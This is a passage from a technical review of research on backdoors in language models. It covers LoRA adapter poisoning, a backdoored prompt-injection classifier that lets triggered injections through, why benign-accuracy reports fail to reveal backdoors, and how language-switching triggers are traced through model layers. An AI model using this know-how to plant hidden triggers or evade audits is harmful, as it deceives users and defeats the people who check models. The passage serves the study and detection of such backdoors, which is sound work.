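Another experiment in the 2025 paper limits what the deletions can prove. Liu and colleagues trained adapters on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples, varying which modules were trainable. Four of the five layouts left the feed-forward modules frozen. Commonsense accuracy here is averaged over eight standard tests of everyday reasoning, and ASR over the three payloads.

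| Modules trained | ASR | Commonsense accuracy | Clean adapter, same modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 100% | 87.51 | 87.55 |
| Query, key | 99.83% | 86.94 | 86.71 |
| Query, key, value | 100% | 87.45 | 87.37 |
| All four attention matrices | 99.50% | 87.63 | 88.23 |
| All seven modules | 99.16% | 87.68 | 87.79 |

The attention-only adapters learned the backdoor as well as the full adapter did, with almost no loss of commonsense accuracy, so the backdoor can be implanted without feed-forward changes. The adapter in the deletion test needed those changes because it was trained with feed-forward modules included, and its backdoor came to depend on them.

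The query-key adapter gave the most surprising result of the five. It changes only how much weight attention gives each token, and frozen weights still compute what attention adds to the vectors. Its success suggests that the base model could already produce all three payloads. Chat models can refuse, insult and comply without new training, so the adapter only had to learn when to trigger each behavior. A payload the base model can't produce, such as a specific false fact, might need changes elsewhere, but the experiments did not include one.

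Liu and colleagues counted 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B, of which 1,299 changed only the query and value matrices. These adapters have no feed-forward part to scan or delete, but they can still carry a backdoor with an attack success rate near 100%, so a check that skips them could miss a backdoor.

Commonsense accuracy also understates how much this kind of training harms benign performance. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, clean adapters averaged 43.7% and those trained on the mixture averaged 16.88%. All five layouts, including the one with all seven modules, lost more than half of their coding accuracy.

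### What a feed-forward-only backdoor costs an ordinary adapter

Liu and colleagues also combined feed-forward-only backdoors with separately trained benign adapters. They tested these combinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on commonsense reasoning, MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and MBPP, where an answer counts if the model's first program passes the tests. They used two trigger arrangements, in which triggered inputs contained either one of three possible triggers or all three at once. Each figure for a backdoored adapter in the table is an average over three payloads and five layouts of the benign adapter.

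| Base model | Benign task | Benign adapter alone | With backdoor, one trigger | ASR | With backdoor, three triggers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Commonsense | 87.53 | 84.82 | 95.83% | 86.39 | 98.26% |
| Llama | MedQA | 65.03 | 62.68 | 98.00% | 62.74 | 99.50% |
| Llama | MBPP | 43.7 | 34.87 | 99.60% | 40.72 | 99.60% |
| Mistral | Commonsense | 86.18 | 80.54 | 82.36% | 84.42 | 83.03% |
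| Mistral | MedQA | 60.00 | 42.22 | 98.99% | 53.32 | 98.72% |
| Mistral | MBPP | 34.3 | 14.45 | 98.92% | 19.65 | 98.45% |

On Llama, the backdoor lowered commonsense reasoning and MedQA scores by one to three points. Coding scores fell nine points with single triggers but only three when all the triggers appeared together. Mistral's scores fell more in all six comparisons, by a wide margin in five and slightly in the sixth. Its score on MBPP, the coding benchmark, fell from 34.3 to 19.65 (43%) with combined triggers and to 14.45 (58%) with single ones, compared with drops of 7% and 20% for Llama.

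Some of the gap between the two models may arise because Liu and colleagues combined the adapters using different settings for each base model. They also ran each experiment only once. With MBPP's 500 test problems, a single score near 40% has a sampling error of about four points either way. The three-point loss on Llama could therefore be noise, but the losses on Mistral are far too large for that.

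An extra test on Llama used a role-playing adapter that imitates one television character. Its score fell only from 26.79 to 26.16, with an ASR of 96.4%. This counts against the idea that the backdoor mainly damages long answers and leaves multiple-choice ones intact, since role-play requires open-ended writing, as coding does. Code may be easier to spoil, because one wrong token can make a program fail.

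The paper doesn't report the unmodified models' scores on MedQA or MBPP. Users decide whether to keep an adapter by comparing it with the base model, so without those scores we can't tell whether a backdoored coding adapter would still look worth having. A backdoored commonsense-reasoning adapter clearly would on Llama, where the base model scores 70.38.

### The benign adapter's own modules

The averages combine benign adapters with very different results. This table gives the points lost on Llama with single triggers, grouped by the modules each benign adapter changes.

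| Benign adapter's modules | Commonsense | MedQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Query, key | 10.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Query, key, value | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.3 |
| All four attention matrices | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| All seven modules | 0.7 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

Most of the commonsense loss comes from adapters on the query and key matrices, and mainly from one payload, the refusal backdoor, which lowered accuracy from 86.71 to 57.63. With the other two payloads, accuracy stayed above 84. The refusal backdoor in query-key adapters is one of the 15 combinations in the commonsense average, but it accounts for 72% of the total loss. The other 14 lost 0.8 points on average. On Mistral, query-key adapters again accounted for about four fifths of the commonsense loss with single triggers.

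The layouts rank differently on coding. The query-key adapter lost relatively little, while the query-value adapter, which was barely affected on commonsense reasoning, lost 13 points. No layout had the smallest loss on all three tasks, though adapters on all four attention matrices never lost more than two points on Llama. An auditor who finds one benign skill undamaged has therefore learned little about the others.

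A likely cause of the query-key loss is that the refusal payload appeared without its trigger. A model that refuses to answer a multiple-choice question gets it wrong, which would explain why only this payload did so much harm. In tests with incomplete triggers, the hostile payload appeared 4.2% of the time and the refusal payload 3.6%. These rates don't show whether refusals caused the query-key loss, because they are averages over all five layouts and ordinary questions contain no trigger at all.

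In another experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues took finished benign adapters and continued training them on poisoned examples. Average ASR on Llama was 99.83%, but average commonsense accuracy fell to 41.28%. With the refusal payload and an adapter on all four attention matrices, ASR was 100% and accuracy was zero on all eight tests. The model had most likely learned to refuse everything, with or without the trigger. The backdoor looks perfect if judged by ASR alone, but any user would quickly notice the refusals.

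### Feed-forward and attention backdoors compared

The paper also includes backdoors placed in the same modules as the benign adapter. When the benign adapter is attention-only, these can be compared with feed-forward-only backdoors. On Llama with single triggers, the attention-only backdoors lowered coding scores far more. With a benign adapter on the query and value matrices, MBPP fell from 43.2 to 4.2 with the attention-only backdoor and to 30.2 with the feed-forward one. With a benign adapter on all four attention matrices, it fell from 44.6 to 1.1 with the attention-only backdoor and to 42.7 with the feed-forward one. The query-key pair was an exception, with scores of 36.1 for the attention-only backdoor and 37.4 for the feed-forward one.

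Size can't explain this, because at equal rank the feed-forward backdoor is larger, yet it did less harm. Overlap between the two adapters is a more plausible cause, since the attention backdoor changes the same matrices that hold the coding skill, but it isn't a complete explanation. When both adapters covered all seven modules, and so overlapped fully, MBPP fell only from 45.8 to 41.9. With the coding adapter still on all seven modules, the feed-forward-only backdoor did worse, at 33.1.

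Combining adapters also weakened some attention backdoors. With commonsense adapters, the three smaller attention layouts had an average ASR between 34% and 43%, compared with 94% to 97% for the feed-forward backdoor. The attention backdoor on all four matrices matched the feed-forward one, at 96.5%. On MedQA, the query-value version kept an ASR of 97%.

Averaging across payloads makes the weaker results hard to interpret. For the query-value layout on commonsense adapters, the 42% average combines 11% for hostile answers, 14.5% for refusals and 100% for compliance with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues count a compliance attack as successful when the answer contains no refusal, and they give no ASR for adapters without a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, a drift that Li and colleagues distinguish from a backdoor, so part of that 100% may not be caused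 by the trigger. Without the compliance payload, the attention backdoor's average ASR in this combination is about 13%, compared with about 95% for the feed-forward backdoor.

Confining the backdoor to the feed-forward modules helped on Llama, mainly because the backdoor survived better when its adapter was combined with another and did less harm to that adapter's coding ability. Backdoor-only adapters worked almost perfectly on their own, whichever modules they used.

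### A contrary result on a larger model

The advantage did not carry over to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues tested on MedQA and MBPP. With attention-only benign adapters, the feed-forward-only backdoor had an ASR of 0.2% to 1.5%. It worked only when the benign adapter also covered the feed-forward modules, with an ASR of 97% to 98%. Attention-only backdoors reached 81% to 99% in the cases where the feed-forward-only ones failed. Benign accuracy barely changed when the feed-forward-only backdoor failed, but a backdoor that doesn't work would be expected to have little effect on it.

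These results suggest that attention carries the backdoor on this model, but the feed-forward results are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues list two combinations of a feed-forward-only backdoor with benign adapters on all four attention matrices. One failed almost completely, while the other had an ASR of about 98%. Training or combination settings probably explain the failures better than any property of feed-forward modules in Qwen. They call their results on this model consistent with the earlier ones and don't discuss the discrepancy. The success of the attention-only backdoors is easier to accept because it agrees with the mixed-training results on Llama.

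### What the deletions establish about location

Saying that a backdoor resides in the feed-forward modules could mean that training tends to put it there when every module is available. The 2025 deletions are good evidence of this for one adapter. Parameter count may partly explain the result. The feed-forward modules hold about two thirds of a full adapter's parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, so training has more parameters to use there, and deleting them removes twice as many as deleting all of attention. The value matrix, whose deletion had no effect, holds only 6%.

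Deleting comparable numbers of parameters would test this. The gate, up and down matrices each hold 22.5% of the adapter's parameters, and the attention modules together hold 32.5%. If deleting the down matrix alone stopped the backdoor but deleting all the attention modules did not, size could not be the explanation. Neither version of the study separated the three matrices. In a later test that equalised the size of the change across groups of modules and layers, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that altering the late layers reduced ASR more than altering the feed-forward modules did.

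The attention-only adapters show that attention modules can also hold a backdoor, so the claim is wrong if it means that only feed-forward modules can. The trigger's signal may also travel outside the feed-forward modules. In the 2025 test, the backdoor did not need the attention updates, which Liu and colleagues deleted, but it may have relied heavily on the original attention matrices. These were frozen but still running, and may well have carried the signal to the place where the model writes its answer.

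The deletions don't show which layers carry the backdoor, because each one removed a module from all layers at once. A backdoor concentrated in four layers and one spread evenly over 32 would both give a result of zero. Locating the backdoor by depth requires intervening on a few layers at a time, which *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) did while also comparing modules. Activation patching on its 28-layer model implicated the gate and down matrices but not the value matrix, which agrees with the 2025 deletions but conflicts with the 2024 sentiment-steering result.

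## Locating the backdoor in a poisoned classifier adapter

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle studied an adapter that turns Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, into a classifier that labels user prompts as injections or benign. A prompt injection is text meant to override the instructions an application has given its model, and developers can use such a classifier to screen what reaches their application. When the trigger precedes an injection, the backdoor makes the classifier label the prompt benign and let it through.

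The trigger was a short citation in the style of a technical standard. The adapter covered all seven modules in all 28 layers at rank 16. Lelle trained it on 546 public examples plus a few poisoned ones, less than 5% of the total in the main experiments. The test set had 116 other prompts, 60 of them injections. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those 60 that the classifier fails to flag when the trigger precedes them.

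### From no backdoor to a reliable one

In a first series, with one training run at each amount of poisoned data, the ASR seemed to jump suddenly from 1.7% at one amount to 100% at the next. The 1.7% is one prompt in 60, the same as for an adapter with no poisoned data, although Lelle describes the jump as a rise from chance. To examine the range between the two amounts, Lelle trained 30 more adapters, using three random seeds at each of ten closely spaced amounts. The table gives the averages for five of the ten.

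| Poisoned examples above the lowest amount | ASR | Standard deviation of ASR | Clean accuracy | Injections caught without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| 7 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| 9 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 95.7% | 93.9% |

Average ASR rises gradually over these steps, although nine extra examples take it from 31% to 94%. In the middle of the range, ASR varied widely between adapters with the same amount of poisoned data, so a single run there is a poor guide to how well the attack works. Lelle attributes this variation to the examples that each seed selected for poisoning. But the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so any of the three could be responsible.

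### Why an accuracy report looks normal

Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at all ten amounts. Three adapters that Lelle trained at the same rank without poisoned data scored 94.0%, 95.7% and 96.6%, so changing the seed affected accuracy about as much as adding the backdoor did. With 116 test prompts, each prompt accounts for almost a percentage point. The sampling error on a single score is nearly four points either way, so a two-point drop caused by the backdoor would be hard to detect.

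A larger test set would reduce that error but still miss the backdoor, because no ordinary test prompt contains the trigger. The backdoor's payload is a missed injection, so the most relevant figure in a standard report is the share of injections the classifier catches. For the poisoned adapters, the averages ranged from 91.1% to 96.1%, compared with 91.7% for the clean adapter in the first series. The false trigger rate, meaning the share of injections missed without the trigger, was therefore 4% to 9%, while the clean adapter missed 8% of the same injections.

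However, a tester would not need the exact trigger. Lelle tried 42 prefixes on an adapter with an ASR of 100%. New citations that shared the trigger's most distinctive term activated the backdoor 92% of the time on average, compared with 20% for citations of other standards with the same structure and 3% for random rare phrases. The adapter had mostly learned to react to one term, and one of the study's two detectors uses such responses to prefixes that resemble the trigger.

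### Patching four layers at a time

To find where the backdoor acts, Lelle compared one poisoned adapter with one clean adapter on 30 injection prompts, all containing the trigger. Lelle ran the clean adapter and stored the output of one module, such as the down matrix, in a window of four consecutive layers. Lelle then ran the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replaced that module's output in those layers with the stored values, and counted how many injections the model still labelled benign. Lelle repeated this for three modules, moving the window one layer at a time to cover 25 windows per module.

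Both runs contain the trigger and only the adapter differs, unlike in usual activation patching. A drop in ASR means the backdoor depended on something in those outputs that the clean adapter doesn't produce.

| Module replaced | Lowest ASR | Prompts still mislabelled, of 30 | Layers at the lowest ASR | Average ASR over all windows | Windows with ASR below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 22 | | | |
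| Value | 46.7% | 14 | 20–23 | 60.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Gate | 10.0% | 3 | 17–20 | 37.1% | 6 of 25 |
| Down | 3.3% | 1 | 18–21 | 27.6% | 13 of 25 |

For the gate matrix, ASR fell to between 10% and 27% in four-layer windows starting at layers 14 to 17, then returned to 30% to 37% in windows starting after layer 22. The down matrix had a strong effect over a wider range of layers. Most windows starting at layer 14 or later gave an ASR below 20%, and those starting at layer 18 or later gave 3% to 17%. Lelle concludes that the feed-forward modules in roughly layers 14 to 25 carry the trigger response, and that the down matrix is the strongest single cause. Lelle gives no figures for single layers and notes that a four-layer window could misplace the peak by up to three layers.

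In Lelle's study, "down projection" means the feed-forward matrix. Some work on adapters, including *LoRAScan* (2026), uses the same name for LoRA's A matrix, so results about one matrix are not evidence about the other.

General damage to the model probably does not explain the low scores. Lelle's standard scoring counts an unreadable answer to an injection as a success for the attacker. If the patching test used the same rule, an ASR of 3.3% means the model labelled 29 of the 30 injections correctly.

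The ranking of the modules is less informative than it looks, because down would probably rank above gate wherever in the feed-forward part the backdoor sat. The down matrix produces everything the feed-forward part adds to the vector, so replacing its output also removes whatever the poisoned gate and up matrices contributed in that layer. Replacing the gate's output leaves the poisoned up and down matrices in place.

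The comparison with attention is also uneven. The attention counterpart of the down matrix is the output matrix, which Lelle did not patch. Lelle calls the value matrix causally uninvolved, although replacing it in the most sensitive window stopped eight of the 22 successful attacks. Because the clean run also contained the trigger, the values stored from it still held whatever the base model encodes about those words. If the frozen attention matrices carry information about the trigger to the end of the prompt, this test would not detect it.

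The late windows have another possible explanation. By the last third of the model, the clean adapter's activations may already encode the correct label. Copying its feed-forward output could then insert the right answer directly, whether or not the backdoor acts at that depth. Gong and colleagues found that an unmodified model selects its tool about two thirds of the way through, so layers 18 to 21 of 28 may be where a model of this kind selects any answer. Patching between two clean adapters that disagree on a prompt would help to test whether the effect at these layers is specific to backdoors.

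Before patching, the poisoned adapter's ASR was also lower than in the main experiment, at 73.3% on the 30 prompts compared with 100% on all 60 test injections. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample and single-seed variation, but a classifier that mislabels all 60 injections must mislabel any 30 of them. So either the prompts weren't drawn from those 60, or the adapter or how it was run differed. The drop from 22 successful attacks to one is still large, but it comes from one pair of adapters under conditions that don't match the main experiment.

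As with any activation patching, the weight changes responsible for the backdoor could also be in earlier layers. Replacing the poisoned adapter's weights in layers 14 to 25 with the clean adapter's would test this more directly.

### Other ranks and other models

Lelle did not repeat the patching at any other rank or in any other model, but did repeat a measurement of how much larger each module's update BA is, on average, in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. The first three columns below are for the 1.5B model.

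| Module | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | +2.16% | +0.87% | +1.79% | +0.42% | +1.47% |
| Key | +1.42% | +1.14% | +1.49% | +0.13% | +1.61% |
| Value | +0.03% | +0.40% | +2.03% | +0.64% | +0.67% |
| Output | +1.89% | +1.40% | +2.11% | +1.06% | +0.99% |
| Gate | +4.55% | +2.91% | +2.59% | +0.77% | +4.11% |
| Up | +3.24% | +2.61% | +1.63% | +1.61% | +2.76% |
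| Down | +2.47% | +1.87% | +1.50% | +0.86% | −1.23% |

Growth was clearly concentrated in the feed-forward modules at ranks 8 and 16, where all three grew more than any attention module. Lelle reads these figures as showing the same concentration in every model and at every rank, but it almost disappears at rank 32. There, the value and output matrices grew more than the up and down matrices, and the attention and feed-forward modules both grew by 1.9% on average. In the 7B model, the output matrix grew more than the gate and down matrices. Most of the poisoned 7B adapters in that column also share one seed, and in that model the seed affected update size more than the poisoning did.

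The size of a module's update is a weak sign of its role in the backdoor. The down matrix mattered most in the patching test, but its update grew least of the three feed-forward modules in the 1.5B model and shrank in Llama. Lelle accepts that the growth ranking does not identify the causal pathway. The evidence that the backdoor sits in the middle-to-late layers therefore still comes from one pair of rank-16 adapters.

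The attack itself carried over better. At the lowest poisoning level in the first table, the 7B adapters averaged 96% ASR, compared with 31% for the 1.5B adapters. The three poisoned Llama adapters were less consistent, with one at about 30% and two mostly above 70%. Llama also showed the clearest sign of reduced benign performance. Its average accuracy was 98.0% without poisoned data and 94.8% with it, although the three poisoned scores that Lelle lists separately average 96.0%. The loss is therefore two to four test prompts.

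### Rank as a second restriction

Halving an adapter's rank removes as many parameters as halving the number of layers it covers, but training can still change every layer. Lelle trained adapters for the 1.5B model at ranks 8 and 32, using the same amount of poisoned data that had given an ASR of 100% at rank 16.

| Rank | Poisoned training runs | ASR | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without poisoned data |
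|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 52.8% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 3 | 100% | 95.4% | 96.6% |

The three rank-8 runs had similar ASRs, from 51.7% to 55.0%, so the weaker backdoor is not due to one seed. The rank-16 figure comes from a single run. Lelle supports it by extrapolating from the three-seed series, which reached 93.9% with one fewer poisoned example. Benign accuracy hardly depended on rank. At ranks 8 and 32, the backdoored adapters scored about one percentage point below the clean ones, a difference of roughly one prompt in 116.

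Lelle interprets the result as a limit on capacity, with a rank-8 adapter having room for the task but not for the whole backdoor. That seems doubtful because the backdoor is so simple, involving roughly one term and one label. The rank-8 adapter may also have learned more slowly. Every adapter trained for the same number of steps, and the rank-8 adapter might have caught up with more training or more poisoned data, but Lelle did not test either. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports a milder trend in the same direction for a different kind of attack. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 in a code-writing model increased the ASR for one type of vulnerability from 53.5% to 64.3%.

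### The theoretical case that LoRA resists backdoors

A year earlier, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, gave a mathematical reason to expect rank to have an effect. They concluded that LoRA is more resistant than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker uses no trigger and flips training labels at random to make the model worse in general.

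Their argument starts from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input x affects the model's output on another input x′:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta F(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta F(x')$$

F is the model's output, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the trainable weights θ. When the gradients for two inputs point the same way, learning from one input also changes the output for the other, but when they are at right angles, the model can learn the two separately.

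For one weight matrix with input vector h, full fine-tuning contributes the term h(x)ᵀh(x′) to the kernel. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first training steps can respond to the input only through Ah. The term becomes h(x)ᵀAᵀAh(x′), and the difference between the two methods is:

$$\Delta = h(x)^{\top}\,(A^{\top}A - I)\,h(x')$$

Let n be the length of h. The matrix AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, so LoRA initially responds to only r of the n possible directions. The response in each has a strength of about nσ², where σ² is the variance of the random numbers in A. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), which gives a strength of one third, compared with 1 for full fine-tuning. In BERT-large, the text classifier that Liang and colleagues mainly tested, n is 1,024 for most matrices, so a rank-8 adapter initially responds to only eight of 1,024 directions.

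Liang and colleagues derive from this that LoRA has lower Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. The link to attacks is informal. A backdoor works best when the gradients for clean and triggered inputs are nearly at right angles, because the model can then learn the payload without disturbing its ordinary answers. Having fewer directions leaves less room for that separation. Examples with flipped labels do the most harm when their gradients line up with those of ordinary examples, which is more likely when there are few directions.

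The proofs assume an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training. The basic version also assumes that only one layer differs between the two methods, though an appendix extends it to LoRA on all linear modules. No theorem concerns ASR itself. One of Liang and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on the constant kernel, because σ² made almost no difference to resistance to flipped labels, although the theory predicts an effect. They suggest that the kernel changes because A changes during training.

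The formula also leaves out LoRA's multiplier α/r, which is 2 in Liang and colleagues' default setup. The multiplier enters the kernel squared, so it raises the strength in each remaining direction from 1/3 to 4/3, above the proof's limit of 1. The intuition may still hold, because LoRA has far fewer directions than full fine-tuning, but the guarantee does not cover these experiments as run.

### Tests of the theory

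Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on binary classification tasks, repeating each run five times. The trigger pushes answers towards one label, so accuracy on triggered inputs falls as the backdoor succeeds. On these inputs, LoRA kept up to 30% more accuracy than full fine-tuning on some tasks and about the same on another. With a trigger based on writing style, accuracy was 85.5% for LoRA and 75.3% for full fine-tuning. With a trigger in the task instruction, it was 53.1% for LoRA and 51.4% for full fine-tuning, so neither method gave much protection. Accuracy on inputs without a trigger stayed the same for both.

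They also tried ranks from 4 to 512. Higher ranks made the backdoor more effective, while flipped labels did the most damage at low ranks. But the low-rank runs used a learning rate ten times that of the high-rank and full fine-tuning runs, so rank was not the only difference.

The advantage was small in a generative model. The payload in this test was answering requests that Llama 3.2 3B would normally refuse.

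| Attack | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 86.87% | 84.85% |

All six rates are multiples of 1/99, which suggests a test of 99 prompts. The differences would then be six, four and two prompts, each small enough to be due to chance. All three favour LoRA, but an attack that works 85% of the time is still serious.

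### How far the two results fit

In both studies, a higher rank makes a backdoor easier to install and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Lelle doesn't compare against a fully fine-tuned model or an adapter trained on randomly flipped labels, so the study can't confirm either half of Liang and colleagues' main conclusion. Lelle's ASR of 100% at rank 16 doesn't contradict them, because they claim only that full fine-tuning would be even more vulnerable.

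The theory does not explain the size of the effect. In the 1.5B model, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers, rank 8 covers 0.5% of the directions and rank 16 covers 1%. Nothing in the argument predicts that ASR should rise from about half to 100% between two such small shares. The 7B result is even harder to explain. That model's vectors have 3,584 numbers, so a rank-16 adapter covers only 0.45% of the directions, slightly less than rank 8 covers in the smaller model. If that share decided the outcome, ASR should have been no higher in the 7B model, but it reached 96%, compared with 53% for the rank-8 adapter, and with less poisoned data. The larger model may learn faster from few examples, which the kernel argument does not account for.

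Liang and colleagues recommend setting the rank as low as the task allows. This could help a company that trains its own adapter on data it hasn't fully checked, but wrong labels would do more damage. It also does nothing about a backdoor already in the base model, which LoRA training can fail to remove, as *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes. A low rank is little reassurance to someone auditing a downloaded adapter, because the attacker chose the rank and could have tested the backdoor before publishing.

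## Following a trigger through the layers of language-switching models

Lelle's patching of the classifier adapter identified a broad range of layers but could not separate recognising the trigger from producing the payload. Researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, have traced a trigger in more detail, using models built partly for this purpose. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters that contain a harmless backdoor. When three particular Latin words appear in English text, the models continue in French. A different set of three words switches them to German.

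The developers implanted this backdoor during pre-training by scattering poisoned passages through trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They did not use LoRA. Pre-training can change every weight, so these models show how a trigger's signal can move through a network, but not where an adapter has to be placed.

The backdoor worked reliably on 1,000 new English documents. The attack success rate was about 90% for both triggers in the smallest model and between 98% and 99.3% in the larger two. Every Gaperon model was trained on the poisoned text, so we can't compare them with a clean version to see whether the backdoor reduced benign performance.

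### Reading the trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) divides the French trigger's route through the 8B model into three stages. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 in the Gaperon studies. The trigger is three words, or nine tokens, at the end of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so information about the whole trigger has to reach that position.

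Most of their tests use activation patching. The run without the trigger has random noise in place of its tokens, and each patch restores one part of the triggered run. For each run they computed a score S, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A logit is the number a model gives to each possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The effect of a patch is then:

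$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{triggered}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median score was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A patch that raised the score from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or about 63%.

To test the first stage, Kulumba and colleagues restored the vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery was low in the first few layers, rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5, and levelled off after layer 7. When they instead restored the vectors at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. So the information is present in the trigger's tokens from the start, and layers 3 to 7, roughly the first 10% to 20% of the model, gather it at the last position.

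Attention does this gathering. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. Kulumba and colleagues restored the heads in layers 3 to 6 one by one. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%, so the gathering is spread over many heads.

Changing the order of the three trigger words usually has little effect. Five of the six possible orders gave an ASR of at least 96%, and the sixth, the full reversal, gave 69.8%. But scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly always stopped the backdoor from activating. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the results together, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The backdoor therefore responds to more inputs than its designers specified, as it did in Lelle's classifier,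 where one term from the trigger was usually enough to activate it.

The exact layers depend on the method. Noise also disrupts the heads that do the reading, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 then recovered 47%, compared with 1% under noise. They say the midpoint stays at layers 4 and 5 with both methods, but the 47% recovery at layer 3 suggests it is earlier when words replace the trigger.

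### Carrying the signal through the middle layers

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues looked for it by training probes (simple classifiers) at each layer to tell French text from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave a probability of French close to 0 through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer. Corrupting the last position at any of those layers still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present even where the probes did not detect it.

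Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers along a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. A linear probe measures how far a vector points in one direction, so adding a component at right angles to that direction doesn't change the probe's reading.

The evidence that the signal is at right angles to the French direction is weak. Kulumba and colleagues calculated the direction from English to French for each of the 30 sentence pairs, and these directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes missed the signal most clearly, the directions varied so much that there was no stable French direction to compare the signal with. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on their patching results. The probes were also trained on only 60 sentences, while each vector has 4,096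 numbers. Many different classifiers would separate so few sentences perfectly, and another one might have picked up the signal.

The probe results establish that a defence looking for signs of French in the middle layers could miss this backdoor. A detector trained on the trigger itself can detect it, as the study of sparse features below shows.

### Turning the signal into French

In the third stage, Kulumba and colleagues restored the output of one feed-forward module at a time at the last position. Restoring the module in layer 31 recovered 62%. Restoring any one of those in layers 5 to 30 had a negative effect, which they attribute to the mismatch between the restored output and the corrupted vectors around it.

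The last feed-forward module's output feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token, so restoring that output copies much of an already computed prediction. The result shows where the model converts the signal into French words, but earlier layers could already have determined the language.

Attention in layer 17 doesn't fit the three stages neatly. Restoring its output recovered 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts. Switching it off didn't reliably stop the backdoor, and Kulumba and colleagues say its role is unclear.

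The account is also based on one trigger in one model. Tests of the German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret, which the paper attributes to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger switches the 8B model to German 98.3% of the time.

### What corrupting the last position damages

Kulumba and colleagues also took the vector at the last position and replaced it, one layer at a time, with its counterpart from a corrupted run. When the corruption was noise, this removed more than 100% of the French signal at every layer, so it pushed the model further from French than corrupting the trigger did. When the corruption used common English words, it removed around 95% at the layers they tested. They call the last position a bottleneck for the whole backdoor.

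The architecture guarantees this in the late layers, because the model predicts every next token from that position, with or without a backdoor. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention layers could have read the trigger again from its other eight positions but did not restore the French output.

The same vector also holds information the model uses to continue the text sensibly, so corrupting it damages more than the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues read ten outputs produced under noise, and six had degenerated into repeated characters, code fragments or web-page tags. They warn that corrupting the last position can produce nonsense with either method. Ten outputs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the team did not measure the damage to ordinary French or to benchmark performance. This evidence suggests that blocking the whole position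 is useful as an experiment but would work poorly as a defence.

### Overlap with ordinary language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the backdoor uses the same attention heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. They patched each head between prompts with the real trigger and prompts with a fake one of the same length, and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation. They then ranked the heads again without triggers, by comparing prompts in the target language with English ones.

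To compare the ten highest heads in each ranking, they used the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together. Suppose five heads appear in both lists. The lists then contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5 / 15 = 0.33. For two lists of ten that share X heads, the formula is:

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

Across the three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to between three and six shared heads. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues found five shared heads for French (0.33) and six for German (0.43). That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is somewhat too low because the most important heads were mostly in the upper third of the model, but even two random lists drawn only from that third would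 share about 0.3 heads, far fewer than five or six.

They conclude that the triggers use the model's existing language components instead of a separate circuit, but only about half of the important heads in the 8B model are shared with those components. They also did not compare against a task unrelated to language, so some of the shared heads might pass on any instruction that affects the next word.

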